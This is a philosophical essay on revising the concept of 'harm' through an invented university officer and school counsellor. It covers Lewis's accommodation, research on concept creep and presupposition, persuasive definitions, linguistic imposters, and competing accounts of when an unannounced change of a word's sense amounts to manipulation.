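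With the revision, the word would no longer convey something people need to know. If a later lecture exposed thirty students to demeaning remarks and left four of them unable to sleep for weeks, it would have harmed four students in the ordinary sense and thirty in the revised sense. The counselling service needs to know about the four. The word might also lose its force. Flanigan and Davis report a similar worry among critics, who fear that if "rape" covers every unwanted advance, people will no longer see rape as an especially grave crime. Critics of a wide sense of "racism" also argue that people may grow complacent if nobody can avoid being racist. The officer could dispute such predictions, but she would need evidence about how people react.

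An opponent would probably say that English already has the word the officer needs, which is "wronged". A stranger who lets himself into your house, naps on the sofa and leaves everything as he found it has wronged you without harming you. In the same way, the opponent would say, the lecturer wronged thirty students without harming them. The historian in the archive strengthens the opponent's case, because it is odd to say that her research harmed her. The officer could exclude the historian by requiring that the remarks be aimed at the person who hears them. She could also reply that universities have procedures for dealing with harm but seldom have any for wrongs. But then she wants people to respond to exposure as they respond to damage, and her audience can ask directly whether exposure deserves that response. The opponent seems to have the stronger argument, though it would be weaker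 if English had no other word for the wrong.

Even if her argument fails, she treats her audience fairly by offering it, because it lets them judge the change for themselves. The following questions test whether a given listener was able to do so.

1. Did she know that the speaker was using the word in a new sense, and what the sense was?
2. Could she work out which cases would change sides?
3. Did anyone give her a reason for the change that she could connect with something she cared about?
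4. Could she have kept the old sense without being penalised for it?

The test does not cover the losses, because someone who knows which cases the revised concept classifies differently can look for the losses herself. It also does not require her to have thought the revision through, since people who ignore a good argument have still had the chance to consider it. The answers can be partial. The officer's colleagues can work out what she means by "harm" from her monthly reports and guess which cases it covers, but nobody has given them a reason to adopt her concept. The newspaper's readers fail the first question, so they have no occasion to ask the others.

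### Leaving the word alone

Flanigan and Davis would advise the officer not to revise "harm". They argue that revising politically charged concepts provokes a backlash, favours educated elites and treats people who use words differently as incompetent. Their alternative, plain language politics, has four steps: find the contested concept, remove it, replace it with terms both sides understand the same way, and state the moral judgement separately. For example, instead of saying that no human is illegal, a campaigner would say that it is unjust to treat unauthorised migrants as criminals. The officer would say that a lecturer made demeaning remarks to thirty students, that none of them was worse off afterwards, and that the university should not have invited him. Readers could check the facts and dispute the judgement without having to learn a new sense of "harm".

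One of their examples shows why the fourth question in the test matters. Betty, who did not go to college, mentions an illegal immigrant who cleaned her gutters. James, a young graduate, tells her that no human is illegal. Betty doesn't want an argument, so she decides to avoid the phrase around him. Her views on immigration are unchanged, but James may think he has persuaded her, and he loses the chance to find out what she believes.

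Their case against revision is weaker where it relies on predicting a backlash, because they infer how people will react to a revised concept from research that is mostly about partisan hostility and moralised politics. Their own translations also show how hard it is to find neutral terms. They suggest that people who define racism as power plus prejudice might as well say that discrimination against straight white men is unproblematic. But someone who accepts that definition can still think such discrimination is wrong, just not racist. She would reject the translation, and the two sides would again be arguing about words.

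Flanigan and Davis also consider the reform of "rape", a word that once excluded, by definition, anything a husband did to his wife. They argue that reformers could have kept the old concept and defined a new offence alongside it, just as nineteenth-century campaigners won property rights for married women without redefining property or marriage. The parallel is not entirely encouraging, since English courts held until 1991 that a husband could not rape his wife. A separate offence might also have suggested that forced sex within marriage was less serious than rape. Plain language is a good rule for a remark to a newspaper, but a statute or conduct code has to name the offence, and the name affects how people treat it.

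### Judging a concept with the concepts one has

People also have to judge a proposed concept with the concepts they already have, which may be the ones at fault. For example, a husband who thought of rape as something like a violation of another man's property would have found the reformers' proposal confused, because it implied that he could rape his own wife.

Queloz's answer begins with the philosopher Adrian Moore's distinction between using a concept in an engaged way, by living by it, and using it in a disengaged way, by understanding it without living by it. Someone who does not keep the Sabbath can still learn what counts as breaking it and what follows for those who keep it. The husband could similarly learn how the reformers classified cases before he decided whether to join them. He would have to decide using the rest of his concepts, but these include force, fear and refusal,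 all of which apply to what he does to his wife. He can make progress as long as the fault in one concept does not affect all the others.

People's concerns can be faulty too. Queloz discusses a gay man in a violently homophobic society who wants others to see him as a "real man" because it keeps him safe. The concept serves that concern, so on Queloz's account he has some reason to use it. Queloz replies that the man's other concerns, such as living honestly, can outweigh this reason. He also counts only concerns that people would endorse on reflection, which excludes any they would drop if they learned how they came by them. This helps, but people also use concepts when they reflect, and Queloz sets aside the question of what may go into such reflection. So a hearer can be in a position to assess a good revision and still reject it, even when the answers to the four questions show that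 the reformer dealt fairly with her.

### Concepts with no single function

Van de Poel (2025) argues in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* that the function of a very general concept may be too indefinite to measure a revision against. A specific concept has a definite function in a definite setting. Designers of self-driving cars, for instance, need a concept of control that helps to reduce risk and to settle who is responsible for an accident. Philosophers have proposed "meaningful human control", which partly concerns whether the car responds to a person's reasons, and we can ask whether it serves those two purposes better than the old concept. The generic concept of control, which people also use when they talk about thermostats, elections and a dignified life, has no single function, and it has so many links to other concepts that nobody can change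 it in isolation.

Van de Poel thinks the authority problem is worse for generic concepts, because no profession has the standing to revise them for everyone. If a government tried, the liberal and democratic reasons Queloz and Bieber give for keeping conceptual change difficult by default would count against it. Van de Poel contrasts this with brain death. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating without any brain activity, doctors needed to know how to treat such patients and when they could remove organs for transplant. A Harvard committee answered these questions with a new, specific concept. He thinks the committee succeeded because it did not try to redefine life or death in general.

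"Harm" is a generic concept, since doctors, judges, parents and ecologists all use it for different purposes. Someone could still have a reason to revise it, because Queloz's form of argument requires only a concern that the new concept would serve, and a concern can belong to one group in one setting. The officer may have a good argument for using the wide sense in the student conduct code, where the aim is to protect students' equal standing. That argument would not apply to a hospital, or to a newspaper whose readers want to know whether anyone was hurt. If this is her only argument, it supports a specific concept for the code, which she could give its own name, such as "dignitary harm".

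She could also use the wide sense temporarily. Van de Poel favours reading Haslanger's definitions of "man" and "woman" as meant to jolt people into noticing injustices they had overlooked, not to replace the ordinary definitions. In a debate about the lecture, the officer might ask her audience to count exposure as harm for an hour, to see what they had missed about the students who showed no distress. They could then return to the ordinary sense and decide what the university owes those students.

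## How repeated use changes a concept without argument

If an officer asked an audience to try out a wide sense of "harm" for an hour, she would have to explain that sense. She never explains it in her monthly reports, but her colleagues may still come to use the word as she does. Philosophers, linguists and psychologists have described several processes that could cause this, though the evidence that these processes change concepts is weaker than one might expect.

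### Accommodation

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) compared a conversation to a baseball game, where the score at any moment determines which moves are correct. The score of a conversation includes what everyone takes for granted, which things are most prominent and how precisely people are speaking. A baseball batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the score does not change to give him the fourth ball he needs. The score of a conversation, however, tends to adjust to what people say. If someone remarks that all Fred's children are asleep, hearers who did not know that Fred had children will normally start to take it for granted that he has. Lewis called this accommodation and said it happens "provided that nobody objects".

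Lewis's account of accommodation extends to revised senses of words, though he did not discuss them. Suppose the officer writes to staff, "Because of the harm done by last week's lecture, the next one will be online." She is announcing a change to the next lecture and takes it for granted that the last one did harm. Staff who missed the lecture, like the newspaper's readers, will probably assume that it hurt people, and they keep the ordinary concept. A colleague who knows that nobody suffered cannot assume that, so unless he objects he has to understand "harm" more loosely, and his concept shifts. Accommodation therefore changes concepts mainly among people who know the facts, who are also best placed to object.

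Vague words give a speaker more room to change the standard of precision. If someone says that Italy is boot-shaped and nobody objects, the standard falls, and "France is hexagonal" becomes acceptable too. If someone denies that Italy is boot-shaped, pointing to the differences, the standard rises and neither description is acceptable any longer. Lewis noticed that standards rise more easily than they fall. The philosopher Peter Unger had argued that hardly anything is flat. If you call the pavement flat, he gets you to agree that your desk is flatter, and since nothing can be flatter than a flat thing, you have to take back what you said about the pavement. Lewis replied that Unger had changed the standard without showing that the new one was more legitimate. He also saw no reason to treat a change as progress towards truth just because it is hard to reverse.

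"Harmless" may work like "flat", which people can apply more or less strictly. If a colleague calls a joke harmless and the officer mentions someone who winced, the colleague may find it awkward to insist that it was harmless, and the fewer things people are willing to call harmless, the more they will call harmful. But this can't take the colleague all the way to the officer's revised sense, because a remark with no ill effect at all is still harmless in the ordinary sense, however strict the standard.

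Accommodation is also easy to undo. Lewis imagined talking about his cat Bruce, who was in the room, and then at length about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, until "the cat" referred to Albert. A single remark that the cat was about to pounce made "the cat" refer to Bruce again. A colleague who goes along with the officer's "harm" during a meeting may go back to the ordinary sense at home. For the change to last, he has to remember her usage or make a habit of it.

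### Whether people check what a speaker takes for granted

People cannot object to a claim they have not noticed. Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, tested whether people are more likely to miss a falsehood in a subordinate clause. They took facts that nearly all students know, falsified some by changing a word, and wrote two versions of each sentence. One sentence combined the false claim that the liver is found only in humans with the true claim that heavy drinking often damages it. The false claim was in the main clause in one version and in a subordinate clause in the other. Thirty-two undergraduates listened to 64 sentences and judged each true or false. On average they caught 16.00 out of 18 false facts in main clauses (89%) and 14.59 out of 18 in subordinate clauses (81%).

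A separate group had no difficulty repeating the sentences word for word, which suggests that the listeners had not forgotten the earlier clauses, even though the main clause always came last. In a second experiment, people who read short paragraphs also reported fewer of the false facts in subordinate clauses.

The difference is small, but these listeners knew to look for errors, and Baker and Wagner expected a larger one in ordinary listening. They cite an earlier study by Baker, in which students read that Ronald Reagan had been governor of Montana, though most of them knew he had been governor of California. Only 24% noticed the problem when their task was to underline anything hard to understand. When Baker warned students that some facts would be wrong, 51% noticed.

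*Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them* (2023) reports three experiments in which German speakers rated how persuasive they found advertisements and political statements. Some versions asserted a point, and others presupposed one, or took it for granted, by using a word such as "too" or "again". The preceding sentence either prepared readers for the presupposition or left it as news to them. As the title indicates, presuppositions were more persuasive than assertions when readers had to accommodate them, which means accepting new information as if it were already established.

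Skimming may not fully explain such results. In earlier German experiments, readers slowed down by 7–8% at a critical word when the context had not prepared them for "too" or "again", which suggests that they were doing extra work rather than skimming what the speaker took for granted. Wording also matters. Masia (2023), in *Recalling presupposed information*, found signs that people process definite descriptions less attentively than verbs that imply a change, such as "stop". If this holds for moral words, readers would be less likely to question "the harm done by the lecture" than "the university must stop harming students".

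These experiments make it plausible that colleagues will let the officer's background remarks pass. The researchers measured whether people caught errors, remembered information or found a message persuasive. They did not measure whether people later used a word differently, so the experiments do not show that letting such remarks pass changes anyone's concept.

### Adopting a partner's words

People who talk to each other for a while tend to settle on the same names for things. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark studied this in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation* (1996) by having one person describe pictures so that a partner could put them in order. When the set included several shoes, pairs needed a specific name such as "loafer". Later, when only one shoe remained and "shoe" would have been enough, they often kept saying "loafer". Brennan and Clark called this a conceptual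 pact, a temporary agreement to think of the object in a certain way. Speakers were more likely to drop the specific name when they got a new partner.

Conversation partners already know the word "harm", but they can align on when to use it. Suppose a student journalist interviews the officer about the lecture. He asks about the students who were "offended", and she answers about the students who were "harmed". By the fourth question he says "harmed" too, partly to be polite and partly to be sure they are talking about the same thirty people.

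Repeating someone else's word may not change a person's concept much. People can use a word without accepting the classification behind it, as an atheist does when he asks his grandmother about her guardian angel. And if a journalist's agreement to use a term is only with the officer he is interviewing, he may drop the term when he talks to his editor. But experiments that gave pairs of people new cards suggest that partners converge partly because they learn what the cards have in common, and people could take what they learn into their next conversation.

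### Learning from examples

Children almost always learn the word "harm" from examples rather than from a definition. They hear people apply it to particular cases and work out what else is similar enough to count. Many psychologists think that adults, too, classify things partly by comparing them with a typical case, called a prototype, or with examples they remember. New examples can therefore change a concept even if nobody comments on them.

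A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a colleague remembers twenty cases that people have called harm, with an average severity of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. The officer's reports add twenty more, each with a severity of 1, so the average falls to (20 × 7 + 20 × 1) / 40 = 4. A lecturer then mocks a student, who feels low for an afternoon, and the colleague rates the severity of this at 3. That is 1 point away from his typical case of harm, but would have been 4 points away before the reports. He is therefore more likely to call it harm, although the officer has never mentioned anything like it.

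The calculation assumes that he puts all forty cases together. If he thinks of the officer's cases as examples of how she talks, his own average stays at 7 and he learns to translate her usage. Repetition alone does not determine which he will do. It presumably also matters whether he hears the same usage from several people and whether he knows that she is using the word unusually.

The most direct experimental evidence comes from *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (2023), by Brodie Dakin and colleagues, which reports five studies with about 1,800 Americans. Participants learned about a harm-related concept from typical examples, from milder and more marginal ones, or from a mixture. The marginal examples led people to define the concept more broadly, so the concept itself changed, at least for the length of an experiment. They also made it seem less serious. This supports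 the critics who fear that widening a word's meaning will weaken its force, and it suggests that the officer may lose some of the concern she hopes to borrow from the ordinary sense.

Payton Jones and Richard McNally changed a concept more openly in *Does Broadening One's Concept of Trauma Undermine Resilience?* (2021). They gave people either a broad or a narrow account of trauma and then showed them a disturbing film clip. The account people received affected what they counted as trauma. Those who regarded the clip as traumatic tended to report more distress, though distress may also lead people to call the clip traumatic. The experiment shows that people can adopt a new concept quickly when it is explained to them, but it doesn't show that unannounced use would have the same effect.

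One series of experiments seems to show that concepts can change without any speaker. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the experimenters told them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money to be consistent. In similar experiments, people who saw fewer threatening faces began to see neutral ones as threatening, and people who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject more ambiguous ones.

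Despite the title, the results may show only changed judgements. Someone who calls a man of average height tall after an hour among jockeys has not acquired a new concept of tallness. Levari himself argued in a 2022 paper that the effect can arise because people judge each item against the range of items they have recently seen. If so, their standard could shift back as soon as the range does. Either way, the finding makes it harder to know what the officer has achieved, because if serious incidents become rare on her campus, her colleagues may start calling milder ones harm without her influence.

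### Keeping the praise and changing the description

A speaker can also change what a word applies to in a single step, by offering a definition that relies on the word's emotional force. Stevenson (1938), in *Persuasive Definitions*, distinguished a word's descriptive meaning, which determines what it applies to, from its emotive meaning, the approval or disapproval it conveys. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning and leaves the emotive meaning largely unchanged.

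In Stevenson's example, an imagined community called people "cultured" if they had read widely and knew the arts. People admired these qualities, so "cultured" became a term of praise. Then someone who cared more about imagination announced that the true meaning of "culture" was imaginative sensitivity. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a page from a French linguistics laboratory, gives Stevenson's dialogue showing how such a definition is used. A lists the gaps in a friend's education and conversation and concludes that he lacks culture. B answers that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and therefore has a deeper culture than many better-educated people. B need not deny anything A has said about the friend. If A accepts B's use of the word, A's admiration for culture extends to the friend, though B has not explained why originality deserves the admiration once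 given to wide reading.

Words like "true" and "real" often signal a persuasive definition. Aldous Huxley made fun of die-hards who explain that conservatism is the true socialism. The officer would do the same if she said that real harm is harm to a person's dignity. Her audience could reject this definition, just as A can always reply that imagination is a fine thing but isn't culture. Still, a claim about what a word truly means sounds like a discovery, so people may not notice that it is a proposal.

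Stevenson's distinction also applies to changes in meaning that nobody states as a definition. Queloz and Bieber take their main historical example from Victor Klemperer, a philologist who recorded the language of the Nazi period. For twelve years, newspapers, radio broadcasts and schoolbooks praised uniformed soldiers as heroes, and people increasingly reserved "heroism" for military bravery and reckless, death-defying acts. The word still expressed the highest admiration, but the examples had changed. A pupil who learned the word from her schoolbooks was unlikely to hear it used for someone who risked his life to hide a fugitive, though he would have been a hero in the older sense.

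Klemperer reports that after the regime fell, he met young people who sincerely wanted to correct what they had learned, but who slipped back into Nazi ways of thinking without realising it as soon as the conversation touched on heroism. This suggests a lasting change in how they classified people and what they inferred, not just a passing judgement. But the evidence is one man's observations, and repetition was not the only influence on these young people. They may have kept beliefs about war and sacrifice that would have shaped their thinking whatever words they used.

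### Linguistic imposters

A new usage is especially hard to question when people mistake it for the old one. *Linguistic imposters* (Kazankov and Yi, 2024) defines a linguistic imposter as a misuse that meets four conditions. People repeat it systematically, believe they are using the word correctly, and misunderstand what the word means. The fourth condition is that the misunderstanding helps explain why they don't notice the error, and not noticing it helps explain why they keep making it.

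One of Kazankov and Yi's examples is "grooming". Child-protection experts use the word for building a relationship with a child in order to exploit or abuse them. Since 2020 many Americans have applied it to lessons that mention sexual orientation or gender identity. The other example is "critical race theory", the name of an academic theory about structural racism, which many people now use for almost any teaching or training about race. The activist Christopher Rufo publicly described the plan for the term: "We have decodified the term and will recodify it". On their analysis, the imposters are the uses of people who follow Rufo in believing that critical race theory simply is what he applies the name to. Rufo's own use is not an imposter, because he knows what the term means.

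A misapplied word is not always an imposter. Kazankov and Yi imagine Alex, who has the ordinary concept of grooming but falsely believes that teachers use these lessons as a pretext for sexual contact with pupils. Cases like this make some of their evidence less conclusive than it looks. They cite an April 2022 survey in which 45% of likely Republican voters agreed that teachers and parents who support such discussions in school are groomers. The survey does not show how many of them misunderstood the word, how many were like Alex, and how many just wanted to express strong disapproval. The evidence of misunderstanding is better for critical race theory. In a Reuters poll, only 5% of those who said they were familiar with it could correctly answer true-or-false questions about its content. Even there, some errors may be about the theory's claims rather than what its name refers to.

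Kazankov and Yi suggest that imposters spread through two effects of repetition. Someone who keeps hearing that such lessons are grooming will at first wonder why. After enough repetition, the statement begins to feel obvious, and it takes little effort to conclude that "these lessons are sexual predation". Repetition also makes this conclusion seem socially acceptable, so people become more willing to state it to those who disagree, which exposes more people to the usage. Repetition could plausibly persuade people without argument in this way, but Kazankov and Yi offer the account as a conjecture and report no experiment that tests it.

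The new usage also affects people who never adopt it. If a lecturer says that she teaches critical race theory, some listeners will think she has admitted to teaching that white people are inherently racist. Kazankov and Yi quote a survivor of grooming who says that the new usage of "grooming" empties the word of its meaning. She can still use the word in the old way, but others are less likely to understand what happened to her.

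They contrast this with changes that people can see. Most shoppers realise that oat milk would not be milk in the older sense, so they can decide whether to go along with the label. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage openly argued about whether to redefine "marriage". An imposter prevents such a debate because there seems to be nothing to decide. Whether spreading an imposter is therefore manipulation depends on what manipulation is.

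By Kazankov and Yi's criteria, the officer's "harm" is a doubtful case. Her own reports are not imposters, because she knows she is using a revised sense. A colleague's reports come close if he copies her usage in the belief that "harm" has always covered exposure. But Kazankov and Yi speak of misuse only where a word's correct use is fairly settled, which usually means that experts agree on it and most speakers defer to them. Child-protection workers can be those experts for "grooming", but "harm" has no recognised experts, so an unannounced change in its meaning is harder to correct.

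### Pressures against a revised meaning

Repetition does not easily change a concept. Allison Koslow argues in *Meaning Change and Changing Meaning* (2022) that research on how languages change gives reformers little hope for their more ambitious projects. A word's current use reflects a balance between many communicative pressures, such as speakers' need to be brief, to be understood and to mark the distinctions that matter to them. Someone who pushes a word towards a new meaning leaves most of those pressures in place, and they tend to push it back towards its old one.

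This might happen with "harm". If the officer's sense spread, doctors, insurers and the university's counselling service would still need a way to say that someone is worse off than before. They might say "actually harmed" or "injured", or keep using "harm" in the ordinary sense, which most of the people they talk to still expect. The officer's colleagues would then get some practice in using the old concept whenever they phoned a hospital or filled in an insurance form.

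Meanings still change. The psychologist Nick Haslam has documented how terms such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" expanded over several decades to include milder cases, a process he calls concept creep. But a word's meaning can change without becoming the one a particular reformer wants. The pressures Koslow describes may have helped these words broaden, since people who seek help or sympathy have reason to use a serious word for their troubles. Her argument is strongest against a reformer who needs millions of people to adopt one precise sense.

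It is weaker for small groups with needs of their own. The officer's colleagues talk mostly to one another, fill in the same forms and handle the same complaints, so a word that covers both insults and injuries may be convenient for them. Reformers can also try to change the pressures themselves, by making people expect others to use the word in the new way and to disapprove of those who don't.

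## When influence on someone's concepts is manipulation

Someone might spread a revised sense of a word by using it without announcing the change. Whether this is manipulation depends on how one defines manipulation. Philosophers usually test their definitions on attempts to change what people do or believe. An invented case shows what these definitions imply about attempts to change a concept.

### A counsellor widens "harm"

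A counsellor at a secondary school thinks that pupils put up with too much contempt from one another. When she talks with them each day, she uses "harm" for any demeaning treatment, whether or not it leaves anyone worse off, and she never mentions that most people use the word more narrowly. Leo, who is fourteen, tells her that his friend Sam joked about his stammer. Leo says he had forgotten the joke by lunch. She asks him what he wants to do about the harm. Teachers have told Leo since he was five that pupils should report harm. He thinks about it overnight and reports Sam.

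Leo reasons that pupils should report harm, that Sam's joke was harm, and that he should therefore report Sam. This follows only if "harm" means the same thing throughout. The joke was harm only in the counsellor's sense, and Leo has no grounds yet for thinking that pupils should report everything she calls harm, because the teachers who gave him the rule were using the word in its ordinary sense, to mean injuries and lasting misery. Logicians call this mistake equivocation, and it is easy to make when a familiar word is given a new meaning.

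### Bypassing or spoiling someone's reasoning

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is appealing but hard to turn into a definition, according to the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. If bypassing reason means that the target does no reasoning at all, hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies. For example, a man who exaggerates a plan's advantages still leaves his friend to deliberate about it. If any non-rational influence counts, the definition covers too much. A graphic film about texting while driving may tell viewers nothing new, and an appeal to the Golden Rule gets people to imagine how they would feel in someone else's place, but neither seems manipulative.

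Leo spends a night thinking, so the counsellor does not strictly bypass his reasoning, but she does affect its quality. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that makes people reason worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. If Sam has mocked Leo for months, Leo may have good reason to report him, but he acted on a rule about harm that he misapplied.

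But Renzo's account requires that the manipulator intend the target to fall short, and the counsellor believes she is helping Leo respond to a reason he had overlooked. Which reasons count also matters. If contempt does call for a report, she has led Leo to do what he had most reason to do, while muddling his reasoning.

### Leading someone into a mistake

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something less relevant. This account fits Shakespeare's Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and misplaced jealousy. It fits pressure less well, because a mother who buys her son a phone after he nags her for a week need not have acquired any false belief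 or unsuitable feeling.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle argues in *Manipulation* (2025) that nagging, flattery, gaslighting and emotional blackmail all induce a mistake. Trickery puts people in a faulty state of mind, while pressure makes them choose against their own better judgement. For example, a mother who is nagged into buying a phone still thinks it is a bad idea when she buys it. This explains why tactics as different as lying and nagging both count as manipulation. But pressure may not always work this way, since a mother might sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

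Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a counterexample to Noggle's earlier account. A politician learns that voters care about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, though she does not care about it herself. Klenk thinks she manipulates the voters, even though they accept a sound conclusion for good reasons. The example is not decisive, because the voters probably do make the mistake of thinking she believes in her cause. It would be stronger if they did not mind what she believed, but then it would be less obvious that she manipulates them.

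Philosophers also disagree about whose standards determine what counts as a mistake. Noggle's 1996 account used the manipulator's own. By the counsellor's standards, Leo is right to classify the joke with injuries, so she hasn't led him into a mistake on that point. Others prefer objective standards, but then we would have to settle whether her concept of harm is better than the ordinary one before we could tell whether she had manipulated Leo. That order seems wrong, because people can spread a good concept by bad methods.

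Leo may also draw conclusions that the counsellor knows are false, such as that the joke damaged him in some way he had not noticed, or that "harm" has always covered jokes like Sam's. If she relies on either belief to get him to report Sam, she is using what she herself considers a mistake, however good her concept of harm is.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily notice it even if they tried to work out what was affecting them. The paper's main argument is that persuasion and coercion are both open, because people who receive an argument or a threat usually know it. People who discover that they were manipulated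 feel played, because they did not understand their own motives at the time. People can allow for an influence once they know about it.

But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows a case from Moti Gorin in which a man competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He openly wants her to relapse, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. He never tries to hide what he is doing, although Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others, or openly make them feel guilty, have usually tried to hide it and failed.

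Klenk also objects that whether someone manipulates should not depend on whether the target finds out. On the hidden-influence account, a car salesman who plays on a customer's pride has not manipulated her if she sees through him. This objection seems weaker, since it is not odd to say that a liar has failed to deceive someone who disbelieves him.

In Leo's case, only the change in the word's sense is hidden, not the word itself. He could discover the change by asking the counsellor what she means, if she would answer honestly, which suggests that the influence is not covert. But it would rarely occur to him to ask, because a boy who wonders why he reported his friend will probably think about the joke, the friendship and the school rules long before he thinks about the meaning of a word.

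Whether the counsellor exploits a vulnerability is also debatable. Leo assumes that she uses words in their usual senses, but everyone has to assume this to talk to other people, so it would be strange to call it a vulnerability. His readiness to believe an adult whose job is to understand his feelings is a better candidate.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk would replace covertness with a condition about how the manipulator chooses a method. On this account, someone manipulates you if they try to get you to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without regard to whether it shows you any reasons you may have to do so. Klenk first called this careless influence, but changed the name to indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) because "careless" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan meticulously.

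The account handles both cases that caused trouble for its rivals. The man who openly tempts his colleague does not care whether he shows her a reason to drink. The politician gives voters good reasons, but only because they win votes, and she would have used slogans if they had worked better. A manipulator does not need bad intentions. The influence only needs a purpose, and Klenk counts the function of a website's design or a recommendation algorithm as one.

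The account's drawback is that it covers so much. It implies that a host manipulates her guests when she plays soft music to help them relax, because she chose the music for its effect and not to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate small children and suspects that this is often permissible, because "manipulation" is not a term of blame on this account. So even if the counsellor meets both conditions, it takes a further argument to show that she has done something wrong.

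Whether she meets them depends on why she speaks as she does. She could have spent five minutes telling Leo why she thinks contempt deserves the same response as injury. If she avoids this because teenagers argue back, she is indifferent in Klenk's sense, even if she is fond of Leo and sure that he has good reasons to report Sam. She might instead ask him how he would feel if Sam had made the same joke to Leo's younger brother. She still wouldn't have mentioned a definition, but she would have chosen a question that helps Leo see why the joke might matter.

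### Where the verdicts differ

The case does not specify what the counsellor intends or what she would say if a pupil asked. Three versions of the case fill in these details.

- The strategist wants pupils to make more reports. She keeps quiet about her sense of "harm" because she expects them to dispute it.
- The explainer wants pupils to adopt her sense. She discusses comparisons with them and would explain the change to anyone who asked.
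- The habitual speaker picked up the wide sense on a training course and has never noticed that her pupils use the word differently.

| Is it manipulation? | Strategist | Explainer | Habitual speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, strictly understood | No | No | No |
| Inducing a mistake, by her own standards | Yes, if relying on a mistake is enough | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Probably | No | No |
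| Indifference to reasons | Yes | No | Only if her usage serves a purpose, such as increasing reports |

Most of the accounts condemn the strategist, but for different reasons. Suppose Leo realises that she is stretching the word and guesses why, but she keeps asking about "the harm" every week until he gives in. Her influence is no longer hidden, and she induces a mistake only if he reports Sam against his better judgement, but she is still just as indifferent to whether he sees a reason.

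The habitual speaker is least likely to count as a manipulator on accounts that require an intention. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Marcia Baron's view that a person can manipulate others by wanting them to do something and being reckless about how she gets them to do it. Suppose Leo's mother rings the school to ask what injury Sam caused. The counsellor now knows how families understand the word. If she still wants pupils to make reports and goes on talking as before, she can no longer claim that she didn't know how families would understand her.

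The counsellor's use of "harm" can also affect people who understand what she means by it. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man pretends to be suicidal to get into a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer, who asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist is not fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. Similarly, Leo's head teacher may know what the counsellor means by "harm" and think the joke trivial. If school policy requires an investigation whenever a pupil reports harm, she has to investigate anyway. A counsellor who planned this would have manoeuvred the head teacher into investigating without changing the head teacher's concept of harm.

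Some philosophers doubt that any single condition covers all these cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argued in a 2025 book that influence is manipulative to the extent that it resembles operating a person like a machine. Features that count towards this include playing on weaknesses, lacking transparency and departing from what people would expect in the situation. The strategist's influence has all three to some degree, while the explainer's has few of them. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people often use mild forms of it to put one another at ease.

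Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, we can set aside the definition of manipulation and ask whether the feature that prompts the charge is objectionable. In the strategist's case, that feature is her reliance on pupils not noticing something they would want to dispute. This is objectionable whether or not we call it manipulation, since she denies them a say because she expects them to object.

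She might reply that the pupils benefit. But *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) points out that manipulators replace the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders who probably lack crucial information. Leo knows whether he and Sam tease each other all the time, while the counsellor knows only what he has told her. Even when she is right about what would help him, she has a reason to prefer an open method if one would work.

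### Whether a choice of sense is a recommendation

The counsellor could also defend herself by saying that her choice of words gave Leo a reason. The philosopher Neil Levy makes a similar argument about nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice. In one of his cases, as Kitsik reports, a doctor tells a patient that 99% of people survive an operation, instead of saying that 1% die, which makes the patient more likely to agree. Levy holds that the doctor is implicitly recommending the operation, that the patient understands this, and that a doctor's opinion is a good reason to have an operation. If so, the wording does not bypass the patient's reasoning. Thomas Grundmann and Levy debated the matter in a series of papers in 2021.

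One objection to Levy is that the recommendation may not be what moves the patient. Suppose she learns that the doctor tossed a coin to decide which figure to mention. If she had been treating the wording as advice, it should now lose its influence. If "99% survive" still reassures her as much as before, it was probably influencing her in some other way, even though a reason was available. Experiments are needed to find out which happens, and the answer may vary from one nudge to another. Kitsik thinks the patient could object even if Levy is right, because the doctor took too much control over her thinking.

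Choosing a sense of a word differs from choosing which figure to give, because the patient can subtract 99 from 100 to work out the figure the doctor left out, but nobody can tell from the word "harm" alone which sense the speaker means. A pupil can take the counsellor's usage as a recommendation to widen the concept only after noticing that she applies the word where other people would not. An eleven-year-old who has learned the word mostly from her does not see that there is a choice, and so receives no recommendation.

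Leo is better placed, because he knows what happened to him and may be surprised to hear her call it harm. He might think she considers contempt as serious as injury, in which case he has understood her recommendation and can disagree with it. Or he might think a counsellor can see damage he can't, and conclude that the joke hurt him more than he realised.

Levy's defence fails if Leo draws the second conclusion. The doctor's opinion can be a reason for the patient because she is right about what her doctor thinks. But Leo would be relying on an opinion the counsellor does not hold, since she does not believe the joke damaged him.

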